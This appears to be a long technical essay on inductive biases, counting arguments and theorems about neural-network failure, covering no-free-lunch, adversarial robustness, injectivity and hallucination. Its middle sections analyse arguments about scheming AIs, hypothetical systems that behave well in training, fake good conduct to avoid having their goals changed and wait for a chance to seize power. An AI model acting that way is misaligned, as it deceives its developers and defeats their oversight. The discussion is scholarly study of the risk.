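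They accept a weaker theorem. For any fixed procedure that turns data into predictions, there is some target on which it does badly and another procedure does well. The theorem shows only that such a target exists, so we can't infer from it how the procedure will do on the targets people care about.

### Real labels are compressible

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested whether real targets look like uniform draws. If a network gives the correct label a probability p, standard coding methods can store that label in about log₂(1/p) bits. Anyone who has the inputs can recover all the labels from these bits and the compressed network, so the length of the full description is their total size.

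Storing CIFAR10's 50,000 training labels directly takes about 166,000 bits. If the labels were uniformly random, the chance of compressing them by 100 bits or more would be less than 2 in 10^30. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels to well below their direct size for CIFAR10 and most of the other data sets they tried, so these labels are almost certainly not uniformly random.

They also took tables of data about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained image networks on the result. The networks still predicted well, although the arrangement of the pixels had no meaning. A bound based on the networks' compressed size accounted for most of this performance. This suggests that photographs and airline delays share enough structure for one general preference for simplicity to help with both.

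Language models showed a similar bias towards simplicity. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a number sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for the sequence got longer. The sequence 0, 3, 8, 15, for example, follows the formula (2 + i) × i. The largest version of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more than the smallest did. GPT-3's training data contained a great deal of patterned text, but untrained copies of GPT-2 also favoured short repeating patterns when they generated sequences of ten symbols.

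These results refute the uniform distribution as a description of real labels. They can't rule out a target that follows a pattern on every input we have checked and is random on the rest, because the labels checked so far would compress equally well. Assuming that the pattern continues is still an inductive step, though all of science relies on it. Goldblum and colleagues also distinguish whether a learner generalises on a given problem from whether it fails on adversarial or unfamiliar inputs, and their experiments don't address the second question.

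### Counting the goals of a scheming AI

A similar count appears in the debate about whether future AI systems will scheme. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Such an AI would understand that it is in training, and might behave well so that training doesn't change its goals, then act on them once it could get away with it. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for an AI that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and was trained with ordinary methods on long, varied tasks.

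Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins. An AI that isn't scheming gets a high reward only if it wants something specific, such as the coins, the reward itself, or something that nearly always comes with them. A schemer could want almost anything in the long run, because collecting coins for now would serve any such goal. Carlsmith sets out the "strict counting argument" as follows:

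1. AIs that don't scheme need fairly specific goals to get a high reward.
2. Schemers can get a high reward with a very wide range of goals.
3. So more of the possible high-reward AIs are schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doesn't endorse the last step, because it assumes that training is equally likely to produce any AI on the list. Most arrangements of car parts aren't a working car, but this doesn't make cars hard to build. Even if there were 2^100 schemers for every non-schemer, 100 steps of gradient descent could cancel the difference if each step halved the number of remaining candidates, and a large training run has far more steps than that.

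A ratio of 2^100, or about 10^30, is also tiny compared with the biases measured in real networks, which favour accurate functions by hundreds of orders of magnitude. But those biases help only if they distinguish schemers from other AIs. If two AIs give identical outputs throughout training, they have the same loss, so the training data do not directly favour either one. Something else would have to favour the non-schemer, such as the extra reasoning that scheming requires.

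The version Carlsmith finds persuasive is the "hazy counting argument". It holds that there seem to be many ways for an AI to become a schemer, so without a strong reason to think training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He compares this to guessing where Bob ate without knowing which cuisine Bob likes. If the town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, the numbers matter somewhat, but they don't make a Chinese meal ten times as likely. The count does make scheming more plausible than an AI gaming its training to get the laboratory's staff a raise, because only one peculiar goal would lead an AI to do that. Carlsmith calls the argument informal and would like a more principled version.

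### The same count predicts that networks overfit

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replace "schemers" in the strict argument with "networks that overfit":

1. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function.
2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on unseen inputs.
3. So more of the networks that fit the training data overfit.
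4. So training will probably produce a network that overfits.

The premises are at least as secure as the original ones, but the conclusion is false. In Belrose and Pope's example, a network learned to add two four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 10^8 possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so 19,999^(10^8 − 992) functions, or about 10^430,096,561, fit the training data. Belrose and Pope report that the share of these functions with more than 50 percent accuracy on other problems was too small for standard software to compute. A calculation with logarithms puts the share below 10^−184,000,000 when functions are tested on all the remaining problems, yet the network generalised.

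Networks can represent the bad functions, as the random-label experiment also shows. Researchers have deliberately trained image classifiers to fit their training data but misclassify other images. These networks scored below 53 percent on a two-class test, while an ordinarily trained network scored 98.5 percent. Their weights were often close to the weights that ordinary training finds.

The parody therefore refutes the transfer premise as applied to functions that fit the training data. Even if most of these functions have a property, it doesn't follow that training will probably produce one that has it.

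Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give all possible outcomes equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. It works for dice because people make dice so that each face is equally likely. In general, its answers depend on how we divide up the possibilities, as in Bertrand's paradox, which they mention. Suppose we draw a random chord across a circle and want the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints uniformly from the circle, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre uniformly, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint uniformly from the disc.

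Neural networks have the same problem. Parity, for example, is far less likely if we give equal weight to each setting of Mingard's clause network than if we give equal weight to each function. Replying that friendly goals will be a small share of the possibilities however we divide them still relies on counting, this time of ways to divide the possibilities, and we would need to know why those ways deserve equal weight.

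The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to variables that explain the others. If an AI's goals explain its behaviour, we could then count goals without counting functions, and the parody would no longer apply. Belrose and Pope deny that goals explain behaviour in this way. They describe a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If the system searched through more plans, it would find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever without operating. It would not start blackmailing its administrators. So a stated internal objective can be a poor guide to behaviour.

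Carlsmith answered that explicit goals do explain people's behaviour. Someone books a flight to New York because they want to be there. If future AI systems plan the same way, their goals will explain their behaviour too, but this alone doesn't make all goals equally likely.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, objected that counting functions, as the parody does, was never sound, and that one should instead count algorithms or settings of the weights. Many different settings compute the same simple function, so counting settings doesn't predict overfitting.

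Suppose, for example, that every program has exactly 1,000 bits and all programs are equally likely. Memorising the training data takes 600 bits, and the other 400 determine the answers to everything else, so 2^400 programs memorise the data. A simple rule that fits the same data takes only 100 bits, and the program ignores the remaining 900. Those 900 bits can therefore be anything, so 2^900 programs compute the rule. This makes the rule about 10^150 times as likely as all the memorising programs together.

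Indifference over programs thus strongly favors simple functions, as in Levin's coding theorem. Hubinger is right that the parody does not refute a count of this kind. But the argument now needs evidence about how much of the relevant space belongs to schemers, and the fact that schemers can have many different goals is no longer enough to support it.

Hubinger agreed that nobody understands the space of network weights well enough to do this count. Alex Turner, whose earlier theorems about power-seeking AI relied on similar counts, responded to a draft of the essay in a memo. He argued that a repaired argument would have to estimate what volume of weight space leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions. Until someone makes that estimate, he thinks the counting arguments provide roughly no evidence that scaling up language models with ordinary training will produce schemers.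 His claim does not cover AI systems deliberately trained to pursue goals on their own, and he still worries about people building those.

None of the existing methods for measuring volume has identified which weights would make a large model scheme.

### What the absence of overfitting tells us

Carlsmith replies that the parody mixes up two kinds of argument. The hazy argument starts from ignorance about what training favours. Suppose a town has many more cinemas than golf courses, so we guess that Bob went to the cinema last week, and then we learn that he went golfing. Our guess was wrong but reasonable, and the mistake tells us little about whether he prefers Chinese or Mexican food. Likewise, someone who knew nothing about neural networks would have been right to take overfitting seriously.

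The other kind of argument starts from a specific claim about training, such as that it favours simple functions. If such a claim explains why networks generalise, it might also count against schemers. Carlsmith thinks good evidence on this would quickly outweigh any counting argument, but that Belrose and Pope's essay hadn't yet supplied it. Belrose and Pope had argued that the hazy version of the counting argument fails too, because the same vague reasoning led researchers to expect overfitting for years.

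Carlsmith's distinction is sound, and the two cases also differ in test performance. A network that overfits does badly on held-out test data, whereas a schemer would do well on it, because it gives the right answers whenever it believes it is in training or being tested. Networks' good scores on new examples are therefore strong evidence against general overfitting but only indirect evidence about scheming. However, we can't work out from ignorance alone how much weight is "substantial". Counting goals can't decide between Carlsmith's 25 percent and the 0.1 percent or less that Belrose and Pope propose, which differ by a factor of at least 250.

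Other critics said that researchers avoided overfitting only after much trial and error, so its absence today doesn't show that the early worry was mistaken. This is partly right. The usual methods for preventing overfitting helped the small Inception network only a little, but researchers also chose the types of unit and the starting weights, and a badly chosen tanh network does generalise poorly. Researchers could make these choices by trial and error because the failures showed up in test scores. Scheming would be harder to correct this way, since a schemer tries to pass the tests.

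The online answers to common questions about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue that an AI may steer toward unintended goals because there are many ways to perform well in training. A later review of Belrose and Pope's essay objected that this argument would apply to every use of deep learning. It cited a video-game experiment in which an AI was supposed to collect a coin but learned the wrong goal. Moving the coin in a few percent of training levels fixed the problem, even though astronomically many strange policies would also have fitted those altered levels. A commenter replied, without giving a calculation, that the unwanted generalisations still outweigh the wanted ones under any reasonable prior.

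### Which goals are short to specify

If training favours simple functions, it matters whether schemers are simpler than other models. Carlsmith finds that people use "simple" in several senses. It can mean that the AI's algorithm would be short if someone rewrote it as ordinary code, or that the algorithm uses few of the network's parameters. Some people also call an outcome simple just because it is likely, which makes the argument circular.

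The argument for expecting schemers is that a huge range of goals could lead an AI to scheme, so training can choose the simplest, while an AI that wants what its developers intended needs one particular goal, which may be complicated. Carlsmith estimates how many parameters the simpler goal could save. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 percent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters. But a schemer also has to understand honesty in order to fake it, so it saves only the extra parameters needed to use that concept as a goal instead of a simpler one. If the model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one in 20 billion of the model's total.

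This makes the saving negligible if simplicity matters only because it frees up parameters for other uses. But under a prior with exponent a = 1, 50 bits change the probability by a factor of about 10^15. Whether the saving matters therefore depends on whether training resembles a draw from such a prior.

Suppose it does, and compare AIs with the same knowledge and planning ability. An AI that directly pursues the intended goal needs h bits to specify that goal, so its probability is proportional to 2^−h. A schemer needs s extra bits for reasoning about training and deciding when to stop behaving well, plus L bits for its own goal, so its probability is proportional to 2^−(s+L). In an efficient code for goals, the values of 2^−L for all goals add up to about 1. If nearly all goals can motivate scheming, the total for schemers is about 2^−s, and the odds of getting a schemer rather than the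 intended AI are

2^−s / 2^−h = 2^(h−s).

| Bits to specify the intended goal (h) | Extra bits for scheming (s) | Odds of a schemer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | About 10^12 to 1 |
| 50 | 50 | Even |
| 15 | 50 | About 1 to 34 billion |

The same prior can thus make schemers almost certain or almost impossible. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued for the first row by noting that "the goal is", with the rest left to chance, is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness". The last row would apply if training made the intended goal very easy to specify. Carlsmith notes that goals that matter during training might be simpler for the model to adopt, and the intended goal and the reward matter a great deal in training.

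This also explains why a simplicity prior counters the overfitting argument but not the scheming argument. A short program can compute addition, while the 992 training answers alone take about 14,000 bits to store, so memorising them is more complex. There is no comparable reason why the intended goal must have a shorter description than the alternatives.

Nobody knows the values of h and s for a real model, and the calculation leaves out disadvantages other than length. A schemer has to keep working out that good behaviour serves its plan, and keep looking for chances to stop behaving well. Carlsmith guesses that this extra reasoning hurts a schemer substantially more than a simpler goal helps it, and suggests that developers could increase the disadvantage by putting models under time pressure. He also points out that the simplicity argument has an odd implication. If training selected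 strongly for simple goals and nothing else, an AI trained to collect gold coins might end up trying to maximise hydrogen, if that happened to be the simplest long-term goal. Carlsmith doubts this would happen, partly because the argument ignores the path that training takes.

Belrose and Pope argue that the known biases of networks count against scheming. One of their reasons is the frequency principle, a preference for functions that rarely change. They argue that a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it can escape. This has some force if the signs are subtle. But a function that depends completely on one part of its input, such as copying the first bit, can still have low average sensitivity, and transformers can learn it. A schemer that waited for one clear signal could be like this, so the frequency principle is weak evidence against it.

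### Too many functions to rule out

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argued in 2024 that nobody can show that a language model is aligned with human values. Researchers learn what a model does mainly by observing it, and any set of observations fits infinitely many functions. For every function that behaves well forever, vastly more behave well until some future condition arises and then misbehave. Like Goodman's "grue", these functions agree with the well-behaved one on everything seen so far. Arvan concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, however much evidence we collect.

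The step from "more numerous" to "more probable" is the transfer premise again, and a non-uniform prior answers it. Infinitely many functions can't all have the same positive probability, because the total would be infinite. Suppose a model has probability 1/2 of behaving well forever, and probability 1/(2n(n + 1)) of first misbehaving on day n. There are infinitely many ways to misbehave, but their probabilities add up to only 1/2. After N days of good behaviour, the probability that it will last forever is

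(N + 1)/(N + 2),

which is 99.9 percent after 1,000 days. The number of bad functions that still fit the evidence is as infinite as before.

The number of possible functions is also finite for any particular model. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights can compute at most 2^(16 trillion) functions. Its developers also have the weights, so they don't have to infer its function from past behaviour alone, although they can't check its output on every possible input.

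Arvan is right that good behaviour so far never proves good behaviour in the future. The reassuring calculation also assumes that every day is a new chance for the problem to appear. If the model would misbehave only when given a real opportunity to seize power, and no test contains one that it treats as real, then a thousand days of good behaviour don't change the probability that it will misbehave. That probability depends entirely on how likely such a function was to begin with.

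## Failure results that do not need a typical function

Counting arguments fail because they assume that a trained network resembles a typical function. Several theorems about failure don't need this assumption. Some hold for almost every setting of the weights, some for random weights, and others for every function that meets certain conditions. Simplicity bias alone isn't enough to dismiss them, so we have to check whether their assumptions fit real networks and real data.

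### Networks that can produce every output

A function is surjective if every possible output comes from at least one input. A surjective model can therefore in principle produce any harmful output, which is why *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) examines which parts of modern networks are surjective.

Their main result concerns pre-layer normalisation, an arrangement that most current language models use. Each block rescales its input x to a vector LN(x) of limited length, applies some function f, and adds the original input back:

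g(x) = x + f(LN(x)).

They proved that g is surjective whenever f is continuous. For example, suppose x is a single number, f(LN(x)) always lies between −5 and 5, and we want an output of 100. The output, x + f(LN(x)), is at most 100 at x = 95 and at least 100 at x = 105. Since it changes continuously, it equals 100 somewhere in between.

In higher dimensions, the same result follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a ball into itself maps at least one point to itself. If the length of f(LN(x)) never exceeds M, the map x ↦ y − f(LN(x)) sends a ball of radius M + ‖y‖ into itself. Its fixed point satisfies x = y − f(LN(x)), so g(x) = y.

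A composition of surjective functions is surjective, so the result extends to a stack of such blocks, as in GPT-style models. The proof doesn't depend on the weights inside f. If they are all zero, then g(x) = x, which is surjective and about as simple as a function can be. A preference for simple functions therefore does not prevent surjectivity.

In a plain network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, by contrast, an output can't fall below its bias term if all the weights leading to it are positive, because ReLU units never produce negative values. Such weights occupy a positive volume of weight space. If each weight is independently equally likely to be positive or negative, a given output has this limitation with probability at least 2^−n for n hidden units, which is about one in a thousand for ten units.

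Softmax attention, the standard kind, isn't always surjective on its own either. For some weight settings, again with positive volume, a token's share of the weighted average shrinks faster than its vector grows, so fixing the first output limits the size of the second. Linear attention, a variant that skips the averaging and needs less compute, can produce almost every output for almost every setting of its weights.

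Whether surjectivity is a failure depends on which inputs lead to which outputs. A model that repeats any text on request can produce every text, including harmful ones, but only for people who already have the text. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge this and find their result more worrying for robots. They proved that for a common type of robot controller, almost any sequence of actions follows from some sequence of observations. It may also be easy to know in advance which movements would do damage.

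They also stress that the existence of an input doesn't mean anyone can find it efficiently. For GPT-2, they found suitable inputs for all 45 sentences they tried, 25 of which consisted of random words. But these inputs were sequences of arbitrary vectors, and a user can only enter tokens from a fixed list, each with its own fixed vector. GPT-2's list has 50,257 tokens, so its one-token prompts can produce at most 50,257 different output vectors. The theorem doesn't establish which outputs ordinary text can produce.

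Surjectivity also fails when a model's output vector becomes its next input. Each block adds only a bounded amount to what it receives, so the second output stays within a fixed distance of the first, and no input can produce two outputs further apart than that.

Gradient descent tends to favour weight matrices of low rank, which is a form of simplicity bias, and a matrix of less than full rank can't reach every output. Jiang and Haghtalab reply that the result still applies because trained matrices are only approximately of low rank. For example, the map (x₁, x₂) ↦ (x₁, 10^−6 x₂) almost erases its second coordinate, yet it reaches (0, 1) from the input (0, 10^6). The bias makes the required input extreme but not impossible. A limit on the size of inputs could exclude it, so the practical importance of the theorem depends on what inputs a system accepts.

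### Why simplicity bias cannot reach a null set

The result for linear attention has exceptions, but they form a null set in weight space. Reweighting a continuous distribution over weights to favour simple functions, however strongly, leaves the probability of these exceptions at zero.

Training also changes the weights, which requires a separate argument. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) gave one for transformers in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They proved that, with probability one, a transformer is injective, meaning that it gives every prompt up to its maximum length a different final hidden state (the vector from which it predicts the next token). *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends this to the model's output probabilities. Injectivity matters for privacy because anyone who stores these hidden states is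 in effect storing the user's text.

The proof for untrained networks has four steps:

1. Take two different prompts, and let h(θ) be the squared distance between their hidden states when the weights are θ.
2. The network consists of smooth operations such as sums, products and exponentials, so h is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. An analytic function is zero either everywhere or only on a null set.
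3. For any two prompts, some setting of the weights tells them apart, so h is not zero everywhere.
4. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of null sets is null.

A gradient step with step size η maps the weights θ to θ − η∇L(θ). It could create collisions with positive probability only by mapping a region of positive volume into a null set. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the derivative of this map is invertible except on a null set of weights, so neither one step nor any finite number of steps can do this.

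Some step sizes do flatten whole regions of weights onto null sets. In *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks*, Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025) give an example with one weight, where the loss is θ² whenever θ is below −2 or above 2. A step size of 1/2 moves every weight in this range exactly to zero in one step, while a step size of 1/4 only halves it. They proved that for almost all step sizes, gradient descent doesn't cause this flattening in networks with fully connected, convolutional or attention layers, including those with ReLU units. The proof doesn't formally cover skip connections, although they expect this extension to be routine.

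The argument works whatever functions training prefers, but it only rules out two prompts having exactly the same hidden state. Training could still bring their hidden states arbitrarily close. To measure how close they get, Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts in each of several language models, about five billion pairs per model, and found no collisions. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, far above the 10^−6 threshold they used to define a collision.

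### Rounded numbers and deleted weights

The injectivity theorem treats hidden states as vectors of real numbers, but computers round them. The smallest GPT-2 model has hidden states of 768 numbers. If each number takes 16 bits, there are 2^12,288 possible states, or about 10^3,699. The model accepts prompts of up to 1,024 tokens, and there are about 10^4,814 prompts of that length. Since prompts outnumber states, some prompts must share a hidden state, although nobody would find such a pair by random testing. With 32-bit numbers there are about 10^7,398 possible states, which is more than the number of prompts, so this argument no longer shows that any two prompts must share a state.

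Coarser rounding of hidden states produces collisions that tests can detect. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no collisions in Llama-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits, but found a small number at 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues instead rounded the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits and still found no collisions.

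The proof that training preserves injectivity also assumes smooth updates. Von Strauss notes that the theorem does not cover clipping weights or gradients, forcing weights back into an allowed range, or updating them at low precision. Engineers commonly clip gradients and use low-precision arithmetic when training large models, so the theorem describes an idealised version of their procedure.

A theorem that holds for almost every choice of weights may also fail when some weights are set to exactly zero. If we set every entry in the vectors for two tokens to zero, the model processes both tokens identically. If we set one row of the matrix that produces a linear attention layer's outputs to zero, one output coordinate is always zero. Surjectivity under pre-layer normalisation holds for all weights, so zeroing some of them does not affect it, but that result requires continuous inputs. The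 injectivity theorem applies to discrete text but requires continuous weights.

### Random networks are simple and still have adversarial examples

Random-weight theorems use the same distributions that produce simplicity bias. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved a version of the bias that Valle Pérez and colleagues had measured. They studied very wide ReLU networks that give yes/no answers about strings of n bits. For large n, the nearest string with a different answer is on average at least

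√(n / (2π ln n))

bit flips away. For a function drawn uniformly at random, it is one flip away. With random flips, a random network's answer changes after about n/3 of them in simulations, and a uniformly drawn function's after two.

On a 10,000-bit input, changing a random network's output takes about 3,300 random bit flips but about 13 well-chosen ones. Random networks are far more robust than a typical function, but 13 flips is only 0.13 percent of the input, and the percentage shrinks as the input gets longer. De Palma and colleagues found that the number of well-chosen flips needed grew with input size in the same way in networks trained on MNIST digits.

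*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) studies random ReLU networks with real-valued inputs, in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. It proves that for any fixed nonzero input x with d coordinates, the network's answer changes within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d from x, up to a logarithmic factor, with probability approaching one as d grows.

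*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended this to a wide range of layer widths and showed that it happens because these networks are nearly linear around each input. For a linear score w · x, the distance from x to the decision boundary is |w · x|/‖w‖. Suppose x has 10,000 coordinates and length 100, and w points in a random direction. Then w · x/‖w‖ approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so the boundary is within a distance of 1 about 68 percent of the time. Moving x a distance of 1 takes a change of about 0.01 per coordinate.

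A linear function is about as simple as a non-constant function can be, so simplicity doesn't prevent these adversarial examples. Extremely deep random ReLU networks don't have them, because these networks compute almost constant functions, which are even simpler. A network's robustness therefore depends on which simple function it computes.

Conversely, *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that adversarial examples for infinitely wide networks are unlikely to be much closer than this distance. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* proves that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples at about the same distance as fully connected ones. Its theorem requires smooth units instead of ReLU, a fixed number of layers, and layers that don't widen too much.

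Real networks can fall far short of the formal requirements. For a network with one hidden layer as wide as the input, the proof by Bartlett and colleagues assumes that this width, d, is at least (C ln d)^240 for some constant C. Even if C is only 1, no width from 3 to about 10^780 meets this requirement, so the theorem as proved covers no network that anyone could build. Bartlett and colleagues probably didn't try to minimise the exponent.

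Experiments at ordinary sizes are therefore more informative. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They scaled every image to length 28, for which the formula ‖x‖/√d gives a distance of 1. For most of the 1,000 digits they tested, they found an adversarial example within a few units of the original. The trained networks were about as fragile as the theory of random networks suggests, though the experiment doesn't show that the cause was the same.

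A random network's boundary has no particular relation to the data, but training can move the boundary farther from the data. Suppose the members of two classes lie around points 20 units apart, with a spread of 1 unit in each of 10,000 directions. A random linear classifier is typically less than 1 unit from changing its answer, but one with its boundary halfway between the two points is typically 10 units from an error.

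### Any error rate puts errors nearby

For some input distributions, no classifier with a given error rate can be robust. Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Nearly every input then has a length close to 100. Suppose also that a classifier misclassifies 1 percent of inputs.

The simplest error region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. If the classifier is wrong whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2.33, it is wrong 1 percent of the time. An input whose first coordinate is zero lies 2.33 from the error region. Since half of all inputs have a first coordinate above zero, half lie within 2.33 of an error.

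The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that no other region of the same probability does better. If errors have probability μ, the share of inputs within a distance t of an error is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For μ = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so at t = 2.33 the share is at least Φ(0), or one half. The formula doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. As that number grows, typical inputs get longer but the distance to an error doesn't, so errors get closer relative to the length of the input.

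| Error rate | Half of inputs lie within | 99 percent of inputs lie within |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 3.61 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.65 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 5.42 |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 |
| One in a billion | 6.00 | 8.32 |

Reducing the error rate from 1 percent to one in a billion moves errors only about two and a half times as far away. For half of all inputs to be at least 10 units from an error, the error rate would have to be below about 10^−23.

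Other error regions give shorter distances. If the classifier is wrong on the longest 1 percent of inputs, those longer than about 101.6, half of all inputs lie within about 1.6 of an error. An error region scattered throughout the space could be much closer. A preference for simple functions can therefore improve robustness by favouring flat boundaries, but only up to the half-space distance.

The 2018 paper *Adversarial Spheres* proves a similar result for inputs on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. For a given error rate, the average distance to the nearest error is largest when the errors form a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. Three trained networks came close to this maximum, so they could have become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

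*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) identifies two assumptions behind most results of this kind. The classifier must make some errors on ordinary inputs, and the inputs in each class must be concentrated, roughly as in the Gaussian example. If the error rate is zero, the inequality gives no bound. Some other results apply to classifiers that make no errors on ordinary inputs, but they depend on how close together the classes are.

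Real photographs don't vary independently in every pixel. If inputs vary equally in only k independent directions, their typical length is about √k, and the half-space distance for a 1 percent error rate is 2.33/√k of that length. This is 2.3 percent for k = 10,000 and 23 percent for k = 100. A 23 percent change would usually be visible.

Human vision gives another reason for caution. Daniely and Schacham point out that adversarial examples are puzzling because people do the same tasks without being fooled by them. People do misclassify some photographs, so if photographs satisfied the Gaussian assumptions, tiny changes to most of them should be enough to cause human errors. Either photographs don't satisfy the assumptions, or such changes exist and nobody has noticed them.

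*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) makes the assumption true by adding Gaussian noise to a photograph. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each pixel and a network misclassifies 1 percent of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within 2.33σ of an error. Treating the error region as a half-space also gives an estimate of the distance from the original photograph to the nearest error. For one image the estimate was 0.081 and the measured distance was 0.159, and for another they were 0.246 and 0.189.

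These estimates are rough, but they link robustness against random noise to robustness against deliberately chosen changes. The paper attributes the benefits of adversarial training (training a network on adversarial examples) on CIFAR10 mainly to lower error rates in Gaussian noise. The link doesn't explain why noise leads networks to make errors that people don't make.

### Fitting noisy labels smoothly takes many weights

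In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, published in 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a result about every function in a family with p adjustable parameters. Suppose we have n training examples with d coordinates each, scaled so that inputs have a length of about 1. If the labels contain noise and a function fits that noise, its Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, at least about

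√(nd/p),

leaving out constants and logarithms. The result requires parameters of reasonable size and inputs that are spread out in the same way as in the Gaussian example.

The proof counts functions without assuming that training picks a typical one. When inputs are spread out over many dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value on most of them, varying by only about L/√d. The chance that one such function, fixed in advance, fits the noise in n labels is about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p functions that differ noticeably, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about

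e^(p − nd/L²).

This is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p). The bound covers all the functions at once, so it applies to whichever one training would select.

The random-label experiment used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 150 million. The small Inception network that fitted the random labels perfectly had about 1.65 million weights. For a network of that size, the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10, and lowering this bound to 1 would take roughly 150 million weights. These figures are only indicative, because the formula omits constants and photographs don't satisfy its assumption about how inputs are spread.

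The bound is stronger for simpler functions. There are at most about 2^K functions with descriptions of K bits, so K can replace p in the calculation, up to a constant factor. Among functions that fit the noise, those with shorter descriptions must be steeper, and functions with descriptions far shorter than n bits can't fit it at all.

The law doesn't apply to a network that learns the pattern in the labels without fitting the noise. A preference for simple functions can help a network do this, especially when training stops early. The law gives no bound if the labels have no noise, and it has limited relevance to large language models that see most of their training text only a few times and don't fit it exactly. Even when the law applies, a high Lipschitz constant doesn't by itself imply that there is an error near any particular input.

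### Proofs that language models must hallucinate

A language model hallucinates when it confidently makes up an answer. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli, 2024) uses the term more broadly, for any answer that differs from the correct one. The paper represents the correct answers by a computable function f from prompts to answers. It proves that for any list of models a computer can generate, there is some f for which every model on the list hallucinates on infinitely many prompts.

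The proof uses a diagonal argument, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that no list can contain all real numbers. The models can be listed as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and all possible prompts as s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. The correct answer to the i-th prompt is defined as some text that none of the first i models gives. If the first three models answer the third prompt with "red", "blue" and "red", the correct answer could be "green". The i-th model is therefore wrong on the i-th prompt and every later one, so every model is wrong on all but finitely many prompts.

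Neither a preference for simple functions nor a world with simple patterns avoids this result. If a short program generates the list of models, another short program computes f by running those models and choosing a different answer. So f has low Kolmogorov complexity, although computing it may take a long time.

The argument's weakness is that f depends on the list of models. The capital of France, by contrast, doesn't depend on what language models output. For any fixed computable f, some program answers every prompt correctly, as a calculator does for addition within its size limits. As with the weaker no-free-lunch theorem, the proof shows that a bad target exists for each list of models, but not that people ever ask about one.

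The paper also considers tasks that take more time than a model has, such as listing every string of n letters. The number of strings grows exponentially with n, so a model whose running time grows only polynomially must fail once n is large enough. This is a real limit on simple, well-defined tasks. But the paper counts "I can't do that" as a hallucination, so the theorem doesn't show that a model must state falsehoods.

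Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues replied in 2025, in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, that a model can be wrong on infinitely many prompts and still have a very low error rate. Every prompt has a finite length, so for any distribution of prompts, very long ones have little total probability. If 99.9 percent of prompts have at most 1,000 tokens, a model that answers all of those correctly has an error rate of at most 0.1 percent, even if it is wrong on every longer prompt. They prove that enough good training data can make the error rate as low as we like.

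Both theorems are correct, but neither gives a useful estimate for a real model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens, so no training set could include the answers to all of them. A model has to infer most answers from patterns, and its success depends on how well its inductive biases match the facts.

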